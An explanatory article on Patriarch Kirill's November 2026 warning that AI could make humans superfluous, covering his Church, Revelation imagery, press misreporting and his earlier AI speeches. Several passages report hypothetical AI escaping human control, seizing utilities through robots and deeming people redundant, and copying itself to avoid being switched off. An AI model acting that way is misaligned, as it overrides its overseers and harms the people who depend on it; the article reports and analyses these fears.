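# Patriarch Kirill's warning that AI could make humans superfluous

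## Who Patriarch Kirill is, and the ideas his warning draws on

On 26 November 2026 Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, said in Moscow that artificial intelligence (AI) makes the prophecies of the Apocalypse seem closer to fulfilment than ever, and repeated a fear that an AI might one day judge people "a redundant link", according to TASS's *Fulfillment of Apocalypse prophecies seems near amid AI development*. He added that only faith in God gives people a chance of controlling such a power, and that Russia is responsible for this "before the whole world", according to Kommersant's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ*.

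### The Patriarch and his Church

Patriarch Kirill has headed the Russian Orthodox Church since 1 February 2009. It is the largest church in Eastern Orthodoxy, a family of self-governing churches that share one faith and have no pope. Patriarchs are elected by a Local Council, in which bishops, priests, monks and laypeople vote, and it chose Kirill in January 2009 by 508 votes to 169. He chairs the Holy Synod, a small group of bishops that runs the Church between meetings of the Bishops' Council, which has the final say on doctrine. His office gives him considerable administrative power and the most prominent religious platform in Russia, but his speeches do not set doctrine.

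Kirill was born Vladimir Gundyaev in Leningrad in 1946. Dubtsova (2023) recounts in *The role of the Orthodox Church in advancing Putin’s war messaging* that the Soviet authorities imprisoned his father and grandfather, both priests, for church work. By the early 1990s he was Metropolitan (a senior bishop) of Smolensk and Kaliningrad, ran the Church's department for external relations, and was already seeking closer ties with the army. Flogaus (2025), in *Holy Rus’ and Holy War*, credits him with starting the Church's cooperation with the armed forces, for which it set up a special department in 1995. Flogaus also credits him with the idea for the vast military cathedral that opened outside Moscow in 2020.

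Kirill is close to the Kremlin. In 2012 he described Vladimir Putin's rule as "a miracle of God", and in October 2022 he wrote to Putin, who was turning 70, that the Lord had placed him in power. Pope Francis warned Kirill that year against becoming "Putin's altar boy". Dubtsova, who read 58 of Kirill's sermons from the first fifteen months of the full-scale war in Ukraine, thinks Francis's phrase misdescribes the relationship. In her account, the Church lobbies for its own aims, has gained power from the alliance, and supplied some of the language the Kremlin now uses to describe Russia. That seems the better reading, and it suggests that Kirill gave his AI speech as an ally of the government with aims of his own, rather than as its mouthpiece or an outside critic.

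Kirill has defended the war in religious terms. On 6 March 2022, ten days after the invasion began, he preached that the fighting had a "metaphysical meaning" and concerned human salvation. That September he said that a soldier who dies doing his duty makes a sacrifice that washes away all his sins. Flogaus reports that many Orthodox, Catholic and Protestant theologians regard this as heresy, because it gives a soldier's death an effect that Christians ascribe to the death of Christ. Kirill also ordered his clergy to pray for victory, and a priest who says "peace" instead of "victory" risks losing his post. Some clergy disagree with him, and about 300 signed a petition for a ceasefire at the start of the full-scale war.

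### The World Russian People's Council

Kirill spoke on 26 November at the plenary session of the 28th World Russian People's Council. The Council is a public organisation and, unlike the councils of bishops, has no part in governing the Church. It first met in May 1993 at Moscow's Danilov Monastery, where clergy, historians, philosophers and political analysts discussed why the Soviet state had collapsed and how Russia might recover.

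Aleksandr Shchipkov, the Council's deputy head, told the Journal of the Moscow Patriarchate that Kirill proposed the Council to the then Patriarch, Alexy II, and kept it going in its first years by his own efforts. Alexy chaired it, with Kirill as his deputy from 1995. Kirill has chaired it since 2009, because its statutes give the chair to the Patriarch.

The Council's meetings bring together representatives of the Church and the state. In November 2026 senators, deputies of the State Duma (the lower house of parliament), officials, scholars and clergy of several religions took part, according to Life.ru's *Единство народа и духовный суверенитет*. The president's envoy to central Russia read out a greeting from Putin, who wrote that the Council's initiatives would help strengthen the unity of the people, according to Vedomosti's *Путин отметил роль Всемирного русского народного собора в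 укреплении единства РФ*. Shchipkov is both a Duma deputy and the rector of an Orthodox university. Kirill told the delegates not to regard the sessions as merely "quasi-political", according to Vzglyad's *Патриарх Кирилл возглавил заседание Всемирного русского народного собора* (2026). He called them an act of the whole Church, clergy and laity together.

Shchipkov claims that the Council's debates on shared values, which began in 2009, led directly to Russia's National Security Strategy of 2021 and a 2022 presidential decree on protecting "traditional values". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the Kremlin didn't necessarily get an idea from the Council just because it came up there first. But outside research supports a weaker version of his claim. Dubtsova traces the term "Russian world", meaning a community of Russian language and culture that extends past Russia's borders,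 from political consultants in the 1990s through Kirill's speeches to the state's official foreign policy concept of March 2023. Kilp and Pankhurst (2023), in *The Role of Moscow Patriarchs in the Promotion of the Imperial Culture*, analysed patriarchs' statements at the Council between 1993 and 2022 and concluded that Kirill's messages helped to restore an imperial self-image in Russian culture.

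In March 2024, the Council issued a decree that called the war in Ukraine a "holy war". The World Council of Churches, an international fellowship that includes the Russian Church, asked whether this was the Russian Church's own position, the Church Times reported. Kordochkin (2025), in *A Holy War?*, says that the Council is not a church body, and Flogaus agrees that the decree is not, strictly, a document of the Church. Yet the 488 delegates who adopted it unanimously included more than 20 bishops, six of them permanent members of the Holy Synod, and the Church published the text on its official website. Kirill's speech on AI has the same ambiguous status. It does not bind Orthodox believers, but he gave it in front of people who write Russia's laws, and most of the Church's leadership is used to following him there.

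### The Book of Revelation

The "Apocalypse" in Kirill's warning is the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. A Christian named John wrote it on the Greek island of Patmos, probably near the end of the first century. Orthodox tradition identifies him with the apostle John. *Apokalypsis* is Greek for "unveiling". The book is a series of visions in which God's enemies dominate the earth and are then defeated.

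People who connect the book with technology usually have chapter 13 in mind. A beast rises from the sea and rules every nation with power it receives from a dragon, who stands for Satan. A second beast works wonders on the first beast's behalf and persuades people to make an image of it. The second beast then gives the image breath so that it can speak, and has everyone who refuses to worship the image killed (13:15). It also makes people take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, and nobody without the mark can buy or sell (13:17). The number of the beast is 666.

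In Revelation, the beast reigns for only forty-two months. Christ defeats it in chapter 19, a final judgement follows, and the book ends with a new heaven and a new earth where there is no more death. A Christian who says the Apocalypse is near is therefore predicting both a catastrophe and the victory of God, though people outside the Church tend to hear only the catastrophe.

Orthodox Christians accept the book as scripture but treat it with some caution. It is the only New Testament book missing from the yearly cycle of readings at their services. Early Christian writers were cautious too. Irenaeus of Lyon, a second-century bishop, considered several names whose letters add up to 666 but declined to choose between them, reasoning that John would have given the name if his readers had needed it.

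The refusal to set dates rests on the words of Jesus. In Matthew 24:36 he says that nobody knows the day or the hour, and in Acts 1:7 he tells his disciples that the times are not theirs to know. The Creed, which Orthodox congregations recite at every Sunday liturgy, says that Christ will come again to judge the living and the dead but gives no date. The same chapter of Matthew also tells believers to stay awake and watch for signs, so a preacher may say that the signs are multiplying. The phrase "seems closer than ever" is permitted because it reports an impression without predicting a date.

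When the Russian state introduced taxpayer numbers around the turn of the century, some believers refused them as the mark of the beast. The Russian Church's Theological Commission answered in February 2001 that accepting a number was not a sin, because an outward sign cannot harm a Christian who has not knowingly renounced Christ. If that is right, no number, chip or computer program can be the mark by itself, because what matters is whom people agree to worship.

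### The Antichrist, the restrainer and the Third Rome

The word "Antichrist" comes from the letters of John, which also mention "many antichrists" already at work. It does not occur in Revelation. Christian tradition combined the Antichrist with the beast of Revelation and a "lawless one" in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians into a single man who opposes Christ, gains power over the whole world shortly before the end, and falls when Christ returns.

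Paul writes that something is holding back the lawless one, who will appear once "he who restrains" is out of the way (2 Thessalonians 2:6–7). The Greek word is *katechon*, usually translated as "restrainer". Theologians have long debated what Paul meant, because he tells his readers that they already know and doesn't explain further. The word is neuter in verse 6 and masculine in verse 7, so it could refer to an institution, a person or both. John Chrysostom, a fourth-century preacher whose commentaries carry great weight in Orthodoxy, thought Paul meant the Roman Empire.

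If Rome holds back the Antichrist, its fall should allow him to come, unless another power takes over its role. Russian churchmen came to believe that Moscow had done so. Constantinople, the capital of the eastern Roman Empire and so the "second Rome", fell to the Ottomans in 1453. According to Flogaus, the Russian Church saw this as a consequence of the union with the pope that the Greeks had accepted at Florence in 1439. Early in the sixteenth century Filofei, a monk of Pskov, concluded that the first two Romes had fallen, that Moscow was the third, and that there would be no fourth.

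Because the doctrine allowed for no fourth Rome, writers of the period held the tsar responsible for the survival of the world. If Moscow ever abandoned the true faith, the Antichrist's rule would follow. The doctrine was soon used to support conquest. After Ivan IV took the Muslim city of Kazan in 1552, painters created a new type of icon in which the returning troops, some with the haloes of martyrs, march behind the Archangel Michael towards the heavenly Jerusalem. In the nineteenth century, writers looking for what set Russia apart from western Europe, including Dostoevsky, revived the idea of a holy Russia with a mission to the world.

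Kordochkin begins his history of the Russian restrainer around 1900, later than Flogaus does, and shows how often the restrainer's supposed identity has changed. Sergei Nilus, a mystical writer now notorious for publishing the forged *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, gave the role jointly to the German, Austrian and Russian monarchies. After the revolution, the Russian Church in exile called the Soviet regime satanic and thought it scandalous to treat it as the heir of the Third Rome. Metropolitan Mitrofan of Murmansk, a present-day bishop of Kirill's Church, has written a book that identifies Stalin as the restrainer during the Second World War. The nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, a prominent figure in the Council, took the political version of the idea from the German jurist Carl Schmitt and has spread it since the 1990s. This history makes it hard to treat the restrainer as a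 settled teaching about Russia, because Paul did not say who the restrainer was and Russian writers have repeatedly given the role to the government they wanted to defend.

Kirill gives present-day Russia the role of holding off the Antichrist. In a sermon of September 2023 he called for the mobilisation of the army, of politics and above all of the Church, so that Russia could remain a "katechontic force". In July 2024 he said that the country had become such a force and could still stop the coming of total evil, which he tied to the appearance of the Antichrist. In 2015, however, he told an audience that "Christ has no chosen peoples", according to Stetson University's *Patriarch Kirill rejects western civilization for Russian people*. A defender could reconcile these statements by saying that restraining evil is a duty, not proof of God's favour. The sixteenth-century doctrine lends this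 some support, because under it Moscow would hold off the Antichrist only for as long as it kept the faith.

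## What Kirill said on 26 November 2026

Kirill gave the speech in the Hall of Church Councils at Moscow's Cathedral of Christ the Saviour, on the second day of a two-day meeting. He had turned 80 six days earlier, and a senior bishop gave him white roses after he closed the session. Two Orthodox television channels, Spas and Soyuz, broadcast the speech live. Radonezh's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл возглавил пленарное заседание XXVIII Всемирного русского народного собора* (2026), a press release from the Patriarchate, describes an official occasion. Kirill spoke first, right after the national anthem. Besides Putin's greeting, officials read out messages from the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament and the head of the Supreme Court. Later speakers included a deputy defence minister and the leaders of two parties in the Duma.

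The delegates had met to discuss the unity of the people and "spiritual sovereignty" as the basis of Russia's development. In their closing document, published by Radonezh as *Соборное слово XXVIII Всемирного русского народного собора* (2026), they wrote that spiritual sovereignty rests on the religious identity of the Russian people and on Christian morality in public life. A spiritually sovereign country, in this sense, takes its values from its own faith and history. Kirill treated AI as another threat to sovereignty.

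### From sanctions to AI

The nationalist newspaper Zavtra printed the address. Kirill began with the sanctions that dozens of countries have imposed on Russia, and said that nothing like this had happened even when the world was split into socialist and capitalist blocs. He denied that Russia had set itself against the civilised world, saying that Russians "hold the very same values". He said that those who wanted to enslave humanity in 1812 and 1941 relied almost entirely on weapons of war, but that their successors also have money, information and a growing range of ways to influence people's minds and feelings, and hope to use them to turn humanity into an obedient mass. Vedomosti reported that Kirill had described AI as one of these ways in an interview for his birthday, when he warned that people could use it to find the weak spots of a mass audience.

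Kirill then addressed the question of why Russia should struggle to be different when it could join the world's mainstream and develop faster. He said that development means bringing out one's own potential, not copying others, just as a living creature develops normally when conditions allow it to show what it can do. By that definition, a country that gives up its independence cannot develop, however rich it becomes.

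Kirill's remarks about AI rest on the same definition. TASS, the state news agency, reported that he doubted humanity could benefit from development if people lost the ability to make independent decisions. On this view, a person who lets a machine decide is in much the same position as a country that lets foreigners decide. Kirill used the word "sovereignty" for both. He called a stronger religious worldview the guarantee of "the sovereignty of all humanity", which would protect people from becoming dependent on AI. Zavtra used that sentence as its headline.

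### The argument about AI

Kommersant quoted Kirill as saying that scientists who develop neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, are already "sounding the alarm" that AI might escape human control. Vesti, the news service of Russian state television, reported that he thought they had serious reasons. He had been calmer in October 2023, when RIA Novosti reported him saying that such an escape was conceivable but impossible in the near future.

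Kirill then said that some people already take AI's advice as objective truth. In the Russian news site Infox's version, he said people have lately come to treat AI as a source of "indisputable" direction. Others, he said, fear that an AI might gain control of all life-support processes through an army of robots and then decide that people are "a redundant link in this production chain". The Russian term for "life support" commonly covers the services that keep a city habitable, such as heat, water and electricity. In this scenario, the AI would have no reason to keep people once they stopped contributing to the process it runs, even if it did not hate them. Kirill asked what fate would then await humanity, and said that the prophecies of the Apocalypse seemed closer than ever to being fulfilled.

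Blind trust in AI and the loss of control that people fear are stages of one process. People who accept a machine's advice without question hand over decisions one at a time. By the time an AI runs the heating and the power stations through robots, they have handed over nearly all of them.

Kirill did not think people could keep up with AI in knowledge. According to Albeu's *Patriarch Kirill warns*, an Albanian summary that draws on the Washington Post, he pointed out that computers beat the best chess players, process vast amounts of information and translate between many languages. He also said that even the most learned scholar could not beat AI, according to a summary by RIAMO, a news agency for the Moscow region. He compared AI with the discovery of nuclear energy and called AI the more powerful force.

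Kirill said people still have two advantages, will and morality, and that they can prove stronger than AI and keep its power under their control "only on this field". According to the radio station Govorit Moskva, he said that a world of unrestrained consumption, pleasure and temptation reduces will and morality to nothing. He asked whether people had any chance of preserving them in modern conditions, and answered that only faith in God gives that chance.

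Kirill told believers not to despair. He said he supposed that the Lord would give Christians the mission of taming this "new incredible force". They would have to prevent the worst scenario, in which humanity might suddenly find itself "on the margins of the universe".

Finally, Kirill turned to Russia. Kommersant reported him as saying that Russians still see world events religiously, and that this will keep neural networks from prevailing over human reason. He also said that the Russian people combine the highest scientific and technical knowledge with sincere faith, according to *Patriarch Kirill said that God would entrust Christians with taming artificial intelligence*, a report by the Ukrainian agency UNN based on the independent Russian outlet Meduza. Vedomosti quoted him as saying that Russia offers an alternative to "the civilisation of consumption" because it proposes a path of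 development founded on lasting spiritual and moral values. He saw in this both a hope and an "additional" responsibility before the whole world.

### What the press changed

Most Russian outlets gave the speech a few sentences, and several of them altered what Kirill had said.

Kirill attributed the fear of redundancy to other people, beginning his sentence with "Others fear that". Kommersant also avoided attributing it to him, writing that such an opinion exists, but Vedomosti wrote that Kirill himself fears it. Vesti attributed the fear to others in its text but left the attribution out of its headline. Mosregtoday, a news site for the Moscow region, presented it as Kirill's opinion that AI may exclude people from production, which is more like a forecast about jobs than a fear that a machine will judge humanity redundant.

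Kirill seems to treat human redundancy as a real possibility, but he does not predict it. Although he reported the fear without attributing it to anyone, he immediately asked what would become of humanity and mentioned the Apocalypse. He later gave Christians the task of preventing a very similar outcome, which he would hardly have done if he thought it impossible.

Some news outlets also dropped his caution about the Apocalypse. Kirill said that its fulfilment "seems" closer. The film website Takoe Kino removed "seems" and put the result in quotation marks, so its headline has him declaring that the fulfilment of the prophecies is close and that AI is the cause. Others turned his remark into a threat. Infox ran a headline that Christians must tame AI or there will be an apocalypse, and Govorit Moskva told its audience that the apocalypse would begin if Christians failed to do so. NSN, another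 Russian news service, headed its report "To avoid the Apocalypse". It also turned his doubt about development under AI into a flat statement that such development cannot benefit humanity.

Which threat Kirill meant matters theologically. Revelation ends with Christ's victory, so a Christian has no reason to want to prevent the end of the world. Kirill told the same Council in 2024 that Christians do not fear the end of the world and are waiting for Christ, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Patriarch Kirill dismisses nuclear fears* (2024). The headlines were partly understandable, because he has said on other occasions that Russia can hold back the Antichrist, which implies that humans can at least delay the end. But in this speech he asked Christians to prevent AI from displacing humanity.

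RIAMO, Govorit Moskva and Infox wrote that Kirill had compared AI with nuclear weapons. Kommersant and RT wrote "nuclear energy", which matches his earlier statements. RIAMO took its report from Ostorozhno, Novosti, a Russian news channel, so the mistake may have spread from there. The mistake is substantial because people can use nuclear energy to light a city or to destroy it, and in Albeu's account that double use was the point of the comparison. A reader who sees "weapons" will assume that Kirill regards AI as purely destructive and wants to get rid of it, but he spoke of taming it.

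The word "oracle" is harder to trace. Albeu, relaying the Washington Post, puts "modern oracle" in quotation marks as if it were Kirill's phrase. HuffPost Greece, which also cites the Post, uses the word without quotation marks to describe what AI might become. The Russian reports instead use "objective truth" and "indisputable" direction. The word therefore probably comes from reporters, although Kirill may have used it in a sentence the Russian agencies did not quote. It conveys his point well either way, since people consulted oracles for answers they did not expect to check.

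### "Only faith in God"

Kirill's conclusion depends on his claim that only people with faith can preserve their will and morality. If people without faith can too, neither Christians nor Russia has a special claim to the task of taming AI.

A single unbeliever of firm character is enough to refute the claim as Kirill stated it, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov is a famous example. He helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, then lost a privileged position by campaigning for arms control and human rights, and spent nearly seven years in internal exile. He practised no religion as an adult, yet he kept both his will and his morality in the face of a powerful technology.

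Christian scripture also gives reason to doubt the claim. Paul writes in Romans 2:14–15 that Gentiles without the law of Moses sometimes do what it requires, because it is written on their hearts. A Christian who accepts this must accept that people outside the faith have a conscience and can act on it.

Kirill could retreat to the weaker but far more plausible claim that conscience is universal but gives way under temptation, and that religious practice strengthens it. Orthodox Christians who keep the Church's fasts go without meat and dairy on well over a hundred days a year, so they regularly refuse things they want and could easily have. Somebody with that habit may find it easier to refuse a convenient machine. But Muslims fast too, and plenty of people learn self-command from a sport, a craft or caring for a sick relative, so on this claim faith is one good source of character among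 several.

He also narrowed his claim, moving from "faith in God", which Muslims and Jews share, to a mission for Christians, with an additional responsibility for Russia. Senior clergy of Russia's other traditional religions were in the hall, and these religions include Buddhism, which has no creator God. The step from "believers in God" to "Christians" needs a reason, and Kirill offered only "I suppose". The Council's closing document is more inclusive. In it, the delegates wrote that Orthodoxy had largely fostered the moral values common to all the peoples of Russia, but that these values appeal to deep qualities which unite all human beings. If so, people of any religion or none could use them to resist dependence on AI.

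Kirill's own remarks expose another weakness in the claim about Russia. He began the speech by saying Russia holds the same values as the countries that oppose it, and later presented it as an alternative to their way of life. He may have meant that Russia remains faithful to values that others profess but no longer practise, which would remove the contradiction. But he had told an interviewer on 20 November that his main disappointment was how little freedom had improved people. According to Vedomosti, he said Russians had gained the right to profess their faith, build churches and raise their children as Orthodox, yet freedom from outside restrictions had not rid people of hatred and indifference. This counts against the idea that Russia's religious revival has already produced the character he thinks AI will require.

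Russia uses AI too. Life.ru's editors used ChatGPT to make the picture for their report on Kirill's warning. If living faith qualifies a country to protect the world from AI, believers in Ethiopia, Poland or Brazil could claim the same responsibility.

### Character and control

Even if faith gives people a firm will and sound morals, it does not follow that they can control AI. Kirill's chess example shows why. Good morals may make a player readier to admit defeat or decline the game, but they don't help the player beat a chess program. To control an AI system, people must understand what it is doing, notice when it goes wrong and have a reliable way to correct or stop it. These are largely engineering problems, and even a devout engineer will fail at them without the right tools.

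In the scenario with the robots, an AI controls heat, water and power and no longer takes instructions. By then it would make little difference whether the people who depend on it are brave or honest, because they would have nothing left to decide.

Kirill's claim that only people have will also fits badly with the fear he passed on. A machine that "decides" people are redundant, and acts on that decision against their wishes, has something that functions as a will, whatever it may lack inside. The developers whose alarm he takes seriously are worried about such machines. He could reply that by "will" he means the freedom to choose between good and evil, which a machine pursuing a goal need not have. That position is coherent, and most Christian philosophers would recognise it. But it makes the human advantage a matter of dignity and responsibility, which does not guarantee that people would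 win a contest with machines.

The argument is much stronger if Kirill was thinking of the period before any contest, when people still choose how much to hand over. A judge who signs whatever sentence a program recommends has voluntarily given up control, and so has a doctor who stops examining patients because the software is usually right. Better engineering would not solve this. The judge and the doctor would need the will to keep doing tedious work that a machine could do, and enough moral sense to feel that they are still responsible for the result. Kirill's remarks about people who take AI's advice as objective truth, and about giving up independent decisions for the sake of development, both concern giving up control in this way, and here he has a good case that character matters.

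The delegates made the point more clearly in their closing document than Kirill did in his speech. They wrote that people are losing control over technology, but that a more acute problem is that a person who trusts machines with decisions and free choice risks losing himself. They called for international measures to reduce the risks of AI, but said the decisive step was for each person to adopt such measures in his own life.

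"Decisive" is too strong. Someone who applies for a loan does not choose whether the bank lets an AI judge the application. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to a faster rival that does not, and even managers with firm principles may give in to that pressure. Such cases need rules that bind everyone at once. Character still matters, because somebody has to want the rules and follow them even when they would gain by breaking them, but private resolve is no substitute for law. The delegates seem to have partly conceded this by asking for international measures.

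### Reactions

All participants in the session, including the legislators, voted for the closing document. That is the clearest sign of official agreement with Kirill's warning, but the delegates endorsed a milder version of it. In the paragraph on AI, they described its evolution as slipping out of control and threatening everyone's freedom. They left out the Apocalypse, the description of humans as a redundant link and the claim that only faith can help. They urged people not to surrender their will and morality, which they called alien to machines, but did not say that anyone needs God to keep them. They made grander claims elsewhere in the document, describing Russia as an "ark" for people who want to preserve traditional morality and as a "restraining force" against leaders with worldwide ambitions, which echoes the restrainer in Paul's letter.

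The Church's spokesman, Vladimir Legoyda, told TASS that Kirill had spent a good part of a recent meeting with German Gref, the head of the state-controlled bank Sber, discussing AI. According to Legoyda, whose account Kommersant reported, Gref and his colleague Alexander Vedyakhin admitted afterwards that Kirill's grasp of the details had surprised them. This is weak evidence of Kirill's expertise, because Legoyda works for him and businessmen tend to be polite about a patriarch. It does show that Kirill has discussed AI with one of the main companies developing it in Russia.

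Ukrainian coverage was hostile. UNN wrote that God would "allegedly" entrust Christians with controlling AI and that the Russian people "allegedly" combine science with faith. It noted that Putin, whom it called a dictator, had said the same day that Moscow must control how Russian AI models behave to keep out "foreign values". It also linked to a July report in which a Ukrainian government centre accused the Russian Church of preparing the ideological ground for more mobilisation. UNN treated the speech as part of the Russian war effort and did not discuss whether Kirill might be right about AI. Ukrainian readers have good reason to distrust Kirill given his record on the war, but his political aims do not settle whether people are too ready to let machines decide for them.

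Outlets further from the war were struck more by the biblical language than by the politics. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea called the warning highly unusual and compared it with the concerns of Pope Leo XIV, who had also insisted that AI must serve people. It said Kirill had gone further than the pope by placing AI in the context of the end times. Albeu drew the same contrast and added that Kirill had given Russia a special role.

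Orthodox Christians hold differing views on AI. OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI*, a survey published before the speech, places Kirill among those who approach AI with "cautious skepticism" and describes the various approaches in the Church as complementary. A priest who is more hopeful about AI can therefore say so without openly contradicting the Patriarch.

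## His earlier warnings about AI, 2024 to early 2026

By November 2026 Kirill had been connecting digital technology with the end of the world for nearly eight years. In a state television interview at Orthodox Christmas in January 2019, he said he did not object to gadgets altogether but warned people against "falling into slavery" to their smartphones, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Patriarch Warns Antichrist Will Control Humans Through Gadgets*. Phones collect data on their owners' location, interests and fears, and he thought outside forces could use it to control people. He called "control from a single point" a harbinger of the Antichrist, whom he pictured at the head of the world wide web.

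In a series of speeches between September 2024 and February 2026, AI replaced the smartphone in Kirill's warnings. His requests varied with the audience. At the culture forum where he gave the first of these warnings, he asked for little except faith. He later asked legislators for laws and teachers for common sense.

### St Petersburg, September 2024

On 11 September 2024 Kirill lectured in the Mariinsky Palace, the seat of St Petersburg's legislature, to an international forum on whether the century's culture would be one of "sovereignty or globalism". The Russian government helped organise the forum. The culture minister and the city's governor attended, and the head of TASS moderated, according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл выступил на X Санкт-Петербургском международном форуме объединенных культур* (2024), a Russian church press release on a Greek news site.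 Caprio's *Kirill* (2024) says the lecture explained why Russia feels called to spread "great values" that the rest of the world seems to have abandoned.

Kirill then took questions, and he talked about AI in his answers. Delfi's *Patriarh Kirill*, an Estonian report based on the Russian agency Interfax, quotes him as saying that AI must not escape human control. He mentioned "apocalyptic horror stories" in which AI takes power over all humanity, but did not endorse them, and said that nobody yet fully understood the subject. He was more definite that human reason was heading for a subordinate position, because it could not compete with AI. He was also more definite that AI would put the existence of human civilisation in real danger if it became able to reproduce other AIs by itself.

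An AI can "reproduce" in two ways. It can copy itself onto other computers, which makes it harder to switch off, or it can design a more capable successor, which designs another, until the people in charge no longer understand what they are supposed to control. Better computer security would help against the copying, but someone would have to supervise AI research itself to slow the redesigning. Kirill did not distinguish between the two or propose a precaution against either.

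He said that human development could be viable only if faith and moral feeling grew at the same time, and that if they weakened, people should expect "the most terrible consequences" from AI. He called faith in God "the only way out", a claim he made two years before the November speech, where it is central. He was inconsistent about how near the danger was. He first said that humanity would enter an apocalyptic age if it lost its religious faith, and later said, without that condition, that apocalyptic times were approaching.

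### The State Duma, January 2025

The Duma speech is the most practical of the series. On 30 January 2025 Kirill opened the Christmas Parliamentary Meetings, where churchmen address lawmakers, and the Patriarchate published the full text as *Доклад Святейшего Патриарха Кирилла на XIII Рождественских Парламентских встречах* (2025). He discussed migration, abortion, housing and the birth rate, then spent some time on swearing, which he called a battle for minds. He said he would turn to AI next because the subject of the human mind had come up.

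He had some reason to expect results. Earlier in the speech he thanked the deputies for several new laws, including a lower rate of social insurance contributions for religious organisations, which he said they had introduced at the Church's request.

Kirill began with the loss of human skills. A program learns from what people have made, then starts to reuse material that it generated itself. Citing unnamed specialists, he said that the human heritage may over time sink into buried "cultural layers" that many people cannot reach or even understand. Machine-learning researchers have studied a related effect called model collapse, in which a model trained mainly on the output of earlier models tends to lose the rarer parts of the original human material first. Kirill, however, was describing damage to people rather than to models. To test his claim, one would have to find out whether people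 stop reading originals once machines can supply a substitute.

He also repeated forecasts that artificial general intelligence, able to think and learn as a human does, might arrive soon. He asked who would win if it stood next to ordinary human intelligence, and answered that AI would, of course. He said that society should use AI, but under "very strict control" by the state and society, and he called it more dangerous than nuclear energy.

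Kirill's most specific request was for the deputies to define by law how much AI may contribute to judicial decisions, a use he knew officials were discussing. He wanted "just human" judgement, which can take account of nuances and follow a moral imperative, rather than "soulless algorithms". His claim about nuances could be tested by giving judges and programs the same cases and comparing what each overlooks. The claim about a moral imperative can't be tested, but it has a practical side, because a defendant can demand reasons from a judge and hold the judge responsible for them. Kirill largely assumed that human courts are just, but Russian criminal courts acquit well under one defendant in a hundred, so their judges use little of the discretion he wanted to protect.

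He then asked for regulation of deepfakes, which are convincing forgeries of a person's image, voice or video. He said they already hinder criminal investigations and ruin reputations, and that even forensic experts cannot always detect them. If they filled much of the media, he warned, nobody could tell truth from lies, and malicious people would have a powerful way to manipulate the public. This worry is sound, and many governments share it. But he also asked for a system to control the "reliability" of what the media carry, which is a far larger request. In March 2022 Russia had made it a crime to spread "false information" about its army, with prison terms of up to fifteen years. A state with such a law could use a reliability system against accurate reporting as easily as against forgeries.

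Finally, Kirill said that practically all the large Western AI programs promote "political correctness" and have become instruments of political manipulation, so Russia's own AI must be sovereign, like its state and culture. He was right that such programs are not neutral about values, since developers choose which answers to reward and which to discourage. Anyone can check this by asking several models the same moral questions. But he gave no evidence that Western developers intend their models as propaganda. His remedy would not produce a neutral model either, because Russian developers would also have to choose which answers to reward, and the Russian state could influence their choices. Kirill, however, wanted AI with Russia's own values rather than neutral AI.

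### The Supreme Church Council, June 2025

On 25 June 2025 Kirill raised the subject at a meeting of the Supreme Church Council, which he chairs and which brings together the heads of the Church's departments. The first item on the agenda was a report on AI by Bishop Siluan of Peterhof, who leads the Church's commission on bioethics. Kirill introduced the report, and the Patriarchate's press service published his remarks.

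He said first that the Russian Church had never rejected scientific and technical progress as such, and that an irrational fear of the future was alien to its tradition. This overstates the Church's record, since in the 1750s the Holy Synod tried to ban books suggesting that other worlds might be inhabited, but it fairly describes the Church's present position. He added that fears of the future were growing worldwide and that someone still had to work out which were rational. He wanted the Church's theologians to help with that work, and welcomed academic research on AI that they could draw on.

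His greatest worry was that many people already choose to talk to a machine instead of a person. Some, he said, use AI as a personal psychologist. He conceded that this was understandable, because talking to a machine can be more effective than talking to a human being, is certainly faster, and is "sometimes" richer in meaning. Few religious critics of chatbots concede so much. The concession makes his argument more serious, because people would tire of machines that were simply poor company. On Kirill's account, people have good reasons to prefer the machine each time, and the harm comes from those choices adding up.

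Kirill thought the harm was to society itself. The Russian word for society, *obshchestvo*, shares a root with the words for community and for contact between people, and he argued that when people lose contact with one another, society decays or even disappears. He asked what the world would be like if people could no longer communicate, and so could no longer love, forgive or feel compassion. He said such people would be unable to tell good from evil, and that this would mean the era of the Antichrist had begun.

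He asked those present to answer in the language of the Church and to give ordinary people reasonable and convincing advice on how to stay fully human in new conditions. Unlike in the Duma speech, he did not ask for a law.

### Sermons, homework and conscience

Over the next eight months Kirill spoke about AI mainly to people who would have to deal with it at work. In October 2025 he told delegates at a church media festival that automating the production of information could damage public trust in the media, and compared programs that turn out masses of content to a factory conveyor belt, according to Vedomosti. In December, in an address published by the Patriarchate's press service, he told Moscow clergy that he knew some priests were using AI to prepare their sermons, which caused him "a certain alarm". He also said that laypeople were taking moral questions to artificial companions.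 He approved AI as a theme for the city's pastoral conferences in 2026, saying that parishioners had already encountered the technology and priests could not leave their questions unanswered.

On 27 January 2026, Kirill told the Christmas Readings, the Church's main education conference, that "thoughtless" use of neural networks could harm children's cognitive abilities and hold back their "culture of thinking", RIA Novosti reported. More than 5,000 people attended the event at the State Kremlin Palace. They included bishops, head teachers, university rectors and the minister of education, according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл возглавил пленарное заседание XXXIV Международных Рождественских образовательных чтений* (2026).

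In the fuller quotations that Tatar-inform, a news agency in Tatarstan, took from the local diocese, Kirill objected to programs that do a child's homework or even sit the exam, but he did not deny the value of AI tutors like those Moscow's schools already use. He also praised online courses and virtual museums, and asked schools to go beyond bans and explain the matter to children and parents. Orthodoxia News Agency reported that he told the teachers no neural network could replace living contact between teacher and pupil, and that they needed more professional support to keep their authority.

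This is the easiest of his claims about AI to test. Unlike most of his warnings, it could be shown to be wrong, and no theological doctrine depends on the result. A school could give one class a program that supplies answers, another a program that gives only hints, and a third no program, then have all three take an exam without help. If Kirill is right, the pupils who received answers should do worst.

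Two weeks later he was far gloomier in a speech to the clergy of the Moscow region, which RIA Novosti reported on 12 February. He said that the arrival of an AI able to replace human intelligence, soul, conscience and morality would be the most dangerous moment in the development of civilisation, which would then certainly rush towards its end. He warned that AI would gradually displace human intelligence in one area after another, and that humanity would face losing the distinction between good and evil. He said that AI has a mind but no conscience, and asked what had happened when terrible people with minds but no consciences came to power.

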